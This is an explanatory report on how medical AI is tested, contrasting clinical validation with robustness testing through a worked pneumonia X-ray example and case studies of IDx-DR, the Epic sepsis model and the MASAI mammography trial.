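# Clinical validation and robustness testing of medical AI: what each establishes and which failures each catches

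## The two kinds of test and the ideas behind them

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software trained on patient data to do a clinical task, such as spotting disease on a scan or estimating a patient's risk of getting worse. Developers, hospitals and regulators test this software in two main ways. Clinical validation tests whether a model's output is accurate and clinically meaningful for its intended use, in the intended patients and setting. Robustness testing measures how the model's performance or output changes when the data or the input is changed in specified ways, such as by using a different scanner, blurring an image, leaving out a blood test or tampering with a file.

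Clinical validation and robustness testing share many methods and some vocabulary, and much of the confusion about them is over terminology.

### A pneumonia model

Suppose a company has built a model that reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. (The model and all its numbers are invented.) The company has to state the model's intended use, meaning what it is for, on which patients, by which users and in which setting. It states that the model flags probable pneumonia on the chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments, so that a radiologist reads those images first. Every later claim about accuracy applies only to that use. A result in children, or in outpatients with a chronic cough, would be about a different use.

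The company collects X-rays from 1,000 adults who fit the statement. To score the model, it needs a reference standard, the method that counts as the truth about each patient's condition. Here, two radiologists review each image together with the patient's laboratory results and how the illness later developed, and a third settles disagreements. They find pneumonia in 300 patients. The model's results compared with their verdicts are as follows.

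| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Model clears | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags, here 270 of 300, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it clears, here 630 of 700, also 90%. Errors in the reference standard can distort both figures. If the radiologists had wrongly included 10 healthy patients among the 300, and the model had cleared all 10, then 10 of its 30 apparent misses would be the radiologists' mistakes, and its true sensitivity would be 270 of 290, about 93%.

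A doctor looking at a flagged image needs another number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Here it is 270 of 340, or 79%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who are free of the disease, is 630 of 660, or 95%. Both values depend on how common the disease is. In a clinic where only 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity give 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, and the positive predictive value drops to 32%. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a systematic review from 2021, warns that many research test sets contain an artificial or balanced mix of sick and healthy patients, so predictive values calculated from them may not be valid.

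The model produces a score between 0 and 1 and raises a flag when the score reaches the decision threshold, which the company has set at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the model might find 285 of the 300 cases but clear only 560 of the 700 others, raising sensitivity to 95% and lowering specificity to 80%. The better setting depends on how much worse a missed pneumonia is than a needless early read, which is a clinical judgement.

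The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. If the pneumonia model has an AUC of 0.96, it correctly orders 201,600 of the test set's 210,000 possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without.

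The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved, the AUC would still be 0.96, although a patient who had a score of 0.8 would now have 0.4. Halving the scores would ruin calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.8 have pneumonia. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that looks for lymphoma in dogs. Unless its developers have calibrated the output to clinical outcomes, a clinician has no sound basis for reading 0.8 as an 80% chance of disease.

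### What regulators mean by validation

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, set out a three-part scheme for evaluating medical software in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017). The document offers principles for each country to adopt and has no legal force of its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it as guidance in its own *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017). The FDA withdrew that guidance in January 2026, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin reported in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), but the scheme's vocabulary is still useful.

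The scheme's first part, valid clinical association, concerns whether scientific evidence links the software's output to the condition in question. For pneumonia and chest X-rays, the company can cite guidelines and published studies. IMDRF contrasts such well-established associations with novel ones, such as those behind a program that combines mood or pollen count with gait and blood pressure to detect the early onset of illness. For a novel association, the maker may need new research before an accuracy figure means much.

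In analytical validation, the maker shows that the software processes its input correctly and reliably, meets its specifications, and gives repeatable results. For the pneumonia model, this includes checking whether the same X-ray gets the same score twice.

In clinical validation, the last part, the maker shows that the output achieves the intended purpose in the target population, in the context of clinical care. The evidence may come from existing studies of the same intended use, from studies of a different use if the maker can justify the extrapolation, or from new data. Among other options, the scheme allows a maker who cannot produce this evidence to change the intended use to one that the available evidence supports.

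In this definition, IMDRF explains "clinically meaningful" as a positive impact on the health of an individual or a population. But the examples of measures in FDA's version of the text begin with sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, which describe agreement with a reference standard. The examples also include the number needed to treat (how many patients must receive an intervention for one to benefit), which does describe an effect on health. The company's 270 of 300 measures agreement with a reference standard and does not show whether any patient got antibiotics sooner.

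None of the three parts explicitly includes robustness. Analytical validation comes closest because it requires repeatability and reproducibility, but a model can give the same X-ray the same score every time and still score a blurred copy incorrectly.

In machine learning, "validation" has a different meaning. Developers usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, compare versions of it and adjust its settings on the validation set, and score the finished model on the test set, which they have kept apart until then. Accuracy on the validation set tends to overstate the model's performance, because the developers picked the version that did well there.

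In *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) examined how the word was used in 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images by deep learning, which is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. In 118 papers (58.7%) "validation" meant tuning alone, in 74 (36.8%) it meant testing alone, and in 9 (4.5%) it meant both. Usage did not differ between medical journals and others. More worryingly, 68 of the papers, about a third, did not test on held-out data at all. Readers who see "validated" in an abstract from this literature therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone tested the finished model on new patients.

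The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) advises companies not to use "validation" for training and tuning in their submissions. It reserves the word for objective evidence that a device consistently fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. From here on, this report uses "validation" in that sense and "tuning" for the other.

### What robustness covers

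Robustness is a looser term. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed what researchers mean by it in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*. They selected 274 records from 8,585 search results and found 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and kind of robustness. They then grouped the kinds of robustness into eight concepts.

| Concept | What varies | Example from the review |
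|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | The input, through how staff or machines acquire and process it | Blur, noise, rotation or compression of an image |
| Missing data | How much of the input is available | Gaps in a record, or a feature that is absent altogether |
| Label noise | The correctness of the labels in the training data | A treatment decision standing in for a diagnosis |
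| Imbalanced data | How often each outcome occurs in the data | 11% of COVID-19 patients died and 89% survived |
| Feature selection and extraction | Which measurements the model relies on, and how stable they are | Texture features of an ultrasound image under different contrast |
| Model specification and learning | The developers' choices in setting up and training the model | Performance over a range of training settings |
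| External data and domain shift | The population, care setting or equipment | Elective against emergency admissions; different CT scanners |
| Adversarial attacks | The input, through deliberate alteration | Replaced words in a clinical note |

Input perturbation was the most common concept, with 142 of the 526 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data was the least common, with 15 (3%). The search may have inflated the first figure because it relied mostly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation". Balendran and colleagues acknowledge that terms such as "stability" or "vulnerability" might have brought in different studies. Their search ended on 1 March 2023, so the review includes almost nothing on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

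The robustness concept that researchers studied depended heavily on the type of data. Missing data came up mainly in work on clinical records. Adversarial attacks appeared only with deep learning, and only one study tried them on clinical notes. Balendran and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the data, since an imperceptible change makes sense for an image but much less for a table of blood results. That explanation is fair, but a shortage of studies on a problem is weak evidence that models are safe from it. If few studies have tested imaging models with part of the input missing, we know little about how those models perform in that situation.

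Label noise, imbalanced data, feature selection and model specification mostly concern how developers build a model. The company would test the finished pneumonia model mainly against altered inputs, missing inputs, new populations or equipment, and adversarial attacks.

Researchers also divide robustness by the origin of the change. Natural robustness is resistance to unintended variation. Pacholec and colleagues describe a lymphoma model trained on samples from a referral centre and then used in rural practices, where it may do worse because disease prevalence, staff, hardware and image capture differ. Adversarial robustness is resistance to changes made deliberately to cause errors. In an image, these changes can be too small to see. A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong answer.

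The tester's method depends on the origin of the change. To test natural robustness, she collects or simulates conditions that occur in practice. To test adversarial robustness, she searches for the most damaging change within a size limit, whether or not it would ever occur by itself. Balendran and colleagues remark that adversarial examples usually come from people who develop or validate models, and that patients and clinicians do not meet them in real care. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, see the distinction as less clear, because an accidental deletion of text or a careless crop of an image can change a model's behaviour as an attack would. In the following sections, "adversarial" refers only to deliberate alterations, and accidental ones count as natural however much damage they do.

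### The contrast in symbols

Write f for the model, x for a patient's input and y for the patient's true condition according to the reference standard. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on the harm of each answer. In the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. Let P be the distribution of patients and inputs under the intended use. Clinical validation, at least the part of it that concerns accuracy, estimates the average loss over P:

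R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can observe all of P, so the company averages the losses over a sample of patients. The pneumonia model made 30 misses and 70 false alarms in 1,000 patients, which gives an estimate of 0.10. The choice of loss function also involves clinical judgement. A company that considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm would use a loss of 5 for each miss, and the same results would give an estimate of 0.22.

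Robustness testing replaces P. In one version the tester picks another distribution Q, such as X-rays with a set amount of blur or X-rays from another make of machine, and estimates R(f, Q). The difference R(f, Q) − R(f, P) is then the cost of the change. In the other version she fixes a set S of allowed changes and looks for the worst result within it:

max R(f, Q), over all Q in S.

Xian and colleagues call these average-case and worst-case robustness. Adversarial testing applies the worst-case idea to each patient's image, searching separately for the change that would do the most harm.

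These quantities can differ widely. Suppose that 50 of the company's 1,000 X-rays came from portable machines, which staff wheel to the bedside of patients too ill to move, and that the model got 20 of those 50 wrong and 80 of the other 950. The average loss over P is still 0.10, but if Q covers only the portable images, the average loss over Q is 0.40. If S contains just the two kinds of machine, the worst case is also 0.40.

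The intended use roughly determines P, but the tester has to choose Q and S. A claim that a model is "robust" has no definite meaning until she specifies the change, its size and the loss she will accept. She may also choose poorly. Xian and colleagues point out that a mathematical limit on the size of a change does not guarantee in practice that the test examples are realistic. They propose that developers write down in advance the conditions that matter for each task. For a program that drafts reports on MRI scans, their example includes images from the four largest scanner vendors, common imaging artefacts, and typing errors in the user's instructions.

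### External validation, claimed by both sides

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a site, period or source that its developers did not use to build it. People who work on clinical validation and people who work on robustness testing both consider it part of their own field.

Kim and colleagues treat external validation as central to clinical evaluation. They say that rigorous testing before clinical adoption requires independent external datasets that represent the target patients, and that a subset split off from the developers' own data is most likely insufficient, even if it was not used in training. Balendran and colleagues instead list "external data and domain shift" among their eight concepts of robustness. In a survey of more than 50 biomedical foundation models, Xian and colleagues found that 9.8% had been tested on data from external sites and 33.3%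 had results on several datasets. They count both as evidence of robustness, but consider the second kind weak because the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of the models. Pacholec and colleagues, by contrast, make external validation the broader category, which includes robustness and stress tests alongside calibration and bias.

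The disagreement is partly about labels, but it also matters in practice. A company that tests its model at one new hospital could report the result as clinical validation, as proof of robustness, or as both, and a reader might count that one result as two pieces of evidence.

From here on, this report classifies external validation by its purpose. It is clinical validation when the new data represent the intended use and the aim is to estimate how well the model performs there. It is a shift test, which is a kind of robustness test, when the aim is to learn how a named change affects performance. If the pneumonia company collects X-rays from adults in the emergency department of a second hospital and reports sensitivity and specificity, it is doing clinical validation. If it runs the model on X-rays from a children's hospital to see how far accuracy falls, it is doing a shift test, because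 children are outside the intended use. The second hospital's images can also be used for a shift test. For example, if that hospital uses a different make of X-ray machine, the company can compare results between the two makes, but it must rule out other differences between the hospitals before attributing any difference in performance to the machine.

The convention is harder to apply when the intended use is broad. "Adults in emergency departments" covers thousands of hospitals, and each is both part of P and a possible Q. A good result at one new site provides some evidence about P, but only a little, because the next hospital may have older machines or sicker patients.

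## How clinical validation works and what it establishes

Before anyone sees a result, researchers make most of the decisions that determine a clinical validation study's value, including who enters the study, what counts as disease, and how good the result has to be. The trial of IDx-DR illustrates these decisions. IDx-DR checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial, which the FDA partly relied on when it authorized IDx-DR. The system was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician also reading the image.

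### The steps of a study

The company behind IDx-DR, which also funded the trial, intended the system for adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. This intended use determined much of the trial's design. The investigators ran the trial in 2017 in 10 US primary care practices, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. None of them had photographed an eye before. If specialist photographers had taken the images, the trial would have measured accuracy for a use the company was not claiming.

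The safest way to sample patients is to enrol everyone who fits the intended use, in the order they arrive. Picking clear-cut cases and healthy volunteers instead causes spectrum bias, an error that arises when the mix of mild and severe disease in a study differs from the mix in practice. Suppose that 200 of the 300 pneumonias in the X-ray company's test set were extensive and 100 were faint, and that the model found 196 of the extensive ones and 74 of the faint ones, for a total of 270 and a sensitivity of 90%. In an emergency department with 100 extensive and 200 faint pneumonias, the same model would find about 246, a sensitivity of 82%.

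Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people. To get enough participants with disease, the trial's statistician, who could not see any results, began seeking out people with high blood sugar partway through, as the protocol allowed. This enrichment supplied 101 of the 198 participants with disease in the final analysis and 218 of the 621 without it. Under the protocol, they corrected the specificity for enrichment but not the sensitivity. Enrichment may have raised the measured sensitivity slightly by adding a larger share of advanced cases, since the system found every participant with more advanced retinopathy and missed only milder cases.

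For the reference standard, certified photographers took stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice the area of retina that IDx-DR analysed. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures by majority vote without knowing the system's output. A participant counted as positive if they had macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, or more than mild retinopathy. But the readers recognized swelling in the photographs of only 6 of the 19 participants whose cross-sectional scans showed it at the very centre. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes another test of IDx-DR, in which the system's sensitivity was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another applied to the same patients.

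Before the study starts, the developers also lock the model, fixing its parameters and threshold. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside firm held the locked system and the results, and the company had no access to either until the end. The study's result applies only to the locked version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two releases of a mammography product on stored examinations. The newer release gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%, but they hardly differed on cancers found between screenings. A hospital that installs an update may therefore be using a model whose accuracy nobody has measured in a trial.

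### The interval around 270 of 300

The pneumonia model's sensitivity of 90% comes from 300 patients, and another 300 would have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Write p for the observed share, n for the number of cases and z for 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. Wilson's formula then gives the two limits:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

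With p = 0.9 and n = 300, the interval runs from 0.861 to 0.929, or about 86% to 93%. If the company repeated the study many times with new patients drawn in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. With 27 of 30 cases found, the measured sensitivity would still be 90%, but the interval would run from 74% to 97%. The 700 patients without pneumonia don't make the estimate more precise, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have it.

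The formula accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled. If the radiologists misjudged some X-rays, or the company left out images that were hard to read, the true sensitivity could lie outside the interval no matter how many patients took part. The interval also doesn't reflect differences between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 (interval 0.81 to 0.83) at the University of Michigan and 0.92 (interval 0.92 to 0.93) at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Both estimates were precise, but neither would have helped predict the AUC at the other site.

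The company should also write down an acceptance criterion, the result that will count as success, before it sees the data. Otherwise it may be tempted to decide afterwards that 90% was the target. With the same 270 cases found, the pneumonia model passes if the criterion is a lower limit above 85% but fails if it is a lower limit above 88%.

In the IDx-DR trial, Abràmoff and colleagues set out to reject the hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75%. They compare their result of 87.2% with an endpoint of 85%, which can be mistaken for the criterion but was the value for which they planned the trial. The interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so they ruled out a sensitivity of 75% but not one of 84%. Specificity was 90.7%, with a lower limit of 88.3%, well above both the 77.5% they tested against and the 82.5% they planned for.

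The two values also determine how many patients a trial needs. Write p₀ for the value to rule out and p₁ for the value the investigators expect. The usual formula is

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

Here z₁ is 1.96, for a 2.5% risk of wrongly declaring success, and z₂ is 1.04, for an 85% chance of succeeding if the model is as good as hoped. With 0.75 and 0.85, the formula gives 149 people with disease, the number in the trial's plan. The planned number of people without disease was higher, at 682, mainly because the gap between 77.5% and 82.5% is half as wide as the gap between 0.75 and 0.85, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

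Excluding patients from the calculation can also make a model look better than it is. Of the 892 people who completed the IDx-DR trial, 73 were excluded because they had no usable comparison. Clouded or ungradable lenses were much more common among them (48%) than among the rest (10%), so the exclusions were hardly random. Forty had no completed grading from the reading centre. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed the system was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, still above 75%. The system rejected the other 33 people's photographs as too poor, and 10 of those people had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed would give a sensitivity of 83% (173 of 208), although a clinic that refers everyone it cannot photograph clearly enough would not miss them.

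Finally, the investigators break the results down by subgroup. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the same sepsis model as Wong and colleagues, at three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 in patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. At the same alert threshold, sensitivity was 35% and specificity 99% in the youngest group, compared with 67% and 68% in the oldest.

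Finding no difference between subgroups is weaker evidence, because a subgroup may contain few people. Abràmoff and colleagues detected no significant effect of race on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 participants they analysed were Asian. If 60 of the 300 people with pneumonia were over 80 and the model found 48 of them, its sensitivity in that group would be 80%, with an interval from 68% to 88%. The company could not tell whether the model had a serious weakness in that group or had missed those cases by chance.

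### Five designs

These steps apply, with variations, to several kinds of study. The table lists these studies roughly in order of how much they can establish about care.

| Design | What the investigators do | Failures it can first expose |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test set | Run the model on stored data | Low accuracy in new patients; poor calibration |
| Reader study | Have clinicians read the same cases with and without the model | Over-reliance on wrong output |
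| Silent deployment | Run the model on live patients and hide its output from those giving care | Late or missing data; too many alerts |
| Prospective accuracy study | Enrol patients under a protocol and give each the reference test | Spectrum bias; inputs that ordinary staff cannot get right |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without the model | No benefit to patients |

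A retrospective test set is cheap and enough to expose poor calibration. The company takes 100 stored X-rays with scores near 0.8 and counts how many of the patients had pneumonia. If it finds 55 instead of about 80, the model overestimates the risk. The count is useful only if the stored set contains a realistic share of sick patients.

Tests on stored data can also overstate a system's performance. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the novices' photographs, a less selected group of patients and a different reference standard. In the laboratory study, experts had graded the same images that the system analyzed, so the system was not penalized for missing disease that those images did not show.

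Stored data also can't show how clinicians will respond to a model. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose breast cancer was diagnosed between screenings, and checked whether it marked the right place. Such a study can suggest how many cancers the system might have caught, but not whether a radiologist would have believed the mark and called the woman back.

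Reader studies test how a model's output affects radiologists' diagnoses. Each radiologist reads the same X-rays twice, usually some weeks apart, once with the model's output and once without. The cases that the model gets wrong are the most informative. Suppose that radiologists working alone recognize 24 of the 30 pneumonias that the model missed, but only 15 when they can see the model's negative result. Over-reliance on the model has then led them to miss nine more pneumonias, which testing the model alone would not have revealed. But the radiologists know that no patient depends on their answers, and they may behave differently on a busy night shift.

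In silent deployment, the model runs on data as they arrive in practice, with gaps and delays, but clinicians don't see its output. The model therefore cannot influence the diagnoses against which investigators later score it. However, those diagnoses usually have to come from routine records. In a prospective accuracy study such as the IDx-DR trial, investigators give every participant a proper reference test and see how the model performs when ordinary staff collect the input.

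None of the five designs is guaranteed to reveal a flawed reference standard. If the model is trained on a faulty definition of disease and every study uses the same definition, the results will be consistent but wrong. When the flaw is found, it is usually because an independent team scored the model against a different definition.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 past hospitalizations there. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552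 with sepsis (67%). Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis.

Singh explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified its cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict sepsis that doctors have already recognized. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic and the Michigan team had measured different things, and Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. The drop to 0.63 therefore does not simply show that the model performed worse when moved to another hospital.

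Later tests of the original version often found that it performed no better. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which was built with a different method and which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. According to Epic's figures from August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations still ran the original.

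Wong and colleagues' 2026 study is the largest independent test of the second version so far, with 227,091 hospital visits. The new version ranked patients better than the original at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original in the same health systems. But the scores are not comparable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With these thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

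Two features of the study probably make the model look better than it is. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model cannot help them. The model was also live during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this circularity but note that the rate of sepsis did not rise after the switch.

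Tuttle and colleagues avoided it by using data from a silent deployment, and they scored the model in two ways. When they took each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86, and there were about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they tested each hour whether the current score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the first method overstates the model's performance because it ignores false alarms early in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. Nurses still have to deal with those alarms when they occur. The result is from one hospital group and the untuned version of the model. Wong and colleagues' analysis by individual score, with a 12-hour window, gave a higher AUC of 0.75 to 0.85, but in both studies the AUC was lower by individual score than by each patient's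 highest score.

Neither team measured whether the alerts helped patients, so eight years after Epic released the first version, these studies of its successor still do not show whether it reduces deaths.

### What authors have to report

If hospitals had known how Epic defined sepsis, they might have asked harder questions in 2018. Reporting standards, which are checklists of what a paper must contain, are meant to make such details public. Journals often ask authors to follow them.

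STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents it as a minimum set of criteria developed from the 2015 STARD list. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires authors to state the intended use of the system, whether it is new or established, and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. It also requires them to state their objectives and hypotheses, which makes it harder to invent an acceptance criterion afterwards.

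The *TRIPOD+AI statement* of 2024 is a 27-item reporting checklist for models that estimate a risk or a diagnosis from several variables. It replaces the 2015 checklist and covers both classical regression and machine learning. Authors have to report, among other things, how they defined and assessed the outcome, how they chose the sample size, how they handled missing data, and how the model performed, with confidence intervals. Wong and colleagues followed it in their 2026 study, so they reported the 30% exclusion at Michigan in a table.

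Neither checklist sets a minimum standard for performance, so a paper can follow either one fully and still describe a poor model. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review, also notes that STARD-AI has grown long enough to discourage people from using it. Randomised trials have a separate checklist, CONSORT-AI, which Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues introduced because of a growing view that AI needs prospective evaluation to show an effect on health.

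### The MASAI trial

The best-known trial of this kind is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, investigators in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, which is the usual practice. In the other group, an AI system first scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

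*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes the early results: screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better guide to patient benefit is the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include tumours that screening missed and tumours that grew quickly afterwards.

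*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that outcome in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper limit of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and at 1.18 it narrowly met that requirement.

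The result is therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reported that AI had reduced interval cancers, but the same article quoted the investigators' correct statement that the trial lacked the statistical power to show superiority. The group with AI also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but the investigators present this comparison as descriptive only.

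Sensitivity did differ significantly, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the share of all cancers, detected and interval, that screening finds. With AI that is 6.4 out of 6.4 + 1.55, or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate with AI had been 1.76, the same as without it, sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the gain comes from the extra detected cancers, and a third from the fall in interval cancers, which may be due to chance. The extra cancers may otherwise have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them early could spare women harsher treatment. They may also include some that would never have become apparent. Longer follow-up could help to tell these apart.

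Even so, MASAI gives much stronger evidence than an accuracy study could. Radiologists used the system in a real programme, knowing that patients depended on them, and the control group shows what would have happened without it. Halving the number of readers for most examinations could well have caused more cancers to be missed, but the trial makes a large increase unlikely. The trial tested a whole way of working. Other studies have used AI as an independent third reader, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, and that arrangement needs its own evidence.

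### Why accuracy often fails to predict benefit

A model with good accuracy can still benefit few patients. Suppose the pneumonia model correctly flags 270 X-rays in the emergency department, and radiologists would have read 190 of them within the hour anyway. Of the other 80, staff act on the flag in 60 cases, and the radiologist reads the image sooner. In 35 of those 60, the doctor had already started antibiotics because of the patient's fever and cough. The remaining 25 patients get treatment earlier, but for some of them this makes no difference. A sensitivity of 90% does not measure any of these later effects.

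The first Epic model lost most of its value in this way. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the Michigan study published in 2021, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics. A model with a higher AUC would have been no more useful if doctors had already recognized the additional patients it flagged.

Accuracy studies also leave out harms and benefits beyond the target disease. IDx-DR looks only for retinopathy and macular oedema. In its trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag 6 of them. An eye doctor might have noticed. But fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, so for many the alternative to IDx-DR is no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases with a standard examination.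 Whether the system prevents blindness depends on how many people with a positive result see a specialist and get treatment, which the trial did not track.

A model that raises many false alarms can still be worth using if alerts are quick to check and missing a case is deadly. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that deaths were 19% lower where emergency departments used sepsis alerts of various kinds. This association doesn't show that any particular model works, but it is a reason not to dismiss a model just because most of its alerts are false.

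Measuring benefit directly is slow and expensive. Interval cancers are so rare that only about 175 occurred among the more than 100,000 women in MASAI, and the result was published more than three years after the last woman enrolled. The trial used version 1.7 of the software, which has since reached version 2.1.

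## Testing for distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. The MASAI trial, for example, tested AI-supported mammogram reading on Swedish women in 2021 and 2022, with the machines and working practices of Swedish clinics. A hospital elsewhere that buys the same software will differ in some of these respects.

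### Four kinds of shift

As before, x is a patient's input and y is the patient's true condition. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each combination of image and diagnosis occurs. It can be split into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y given x) = p(y) · p(x given y).

Here p(x) is the mix of images, p(y given x) is the chance of disease for a particular image, p(y) is the prevalence of disease, and p(x given y) is the mix of images from patients with a particular diagnosis. The table shows each shift occurring alone.

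| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x) | p(y given x) | A hospital serves more people over 80, whose X-rays show more old scars |
| Prevalence | p(y) | p(x given y) | Pneumonia is more common in winter than in summer |
| Acquisition | p(x given y) | p(y) | A new X-ray machine makes the same chest look sharper and darker |
| Relation between findings and disease (concept shift) | p(y given x) | p(x) | A hospital adopts a broader definition of pneumonia, so more patients with the same X-ray count as ill |

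Older patients change the images because their bodies differ, but a given image still carries the same chance of pneumonia. A new machine produces a different image of the same body, so a haze that indicated fluid on the old machine may come from the new one's processing.

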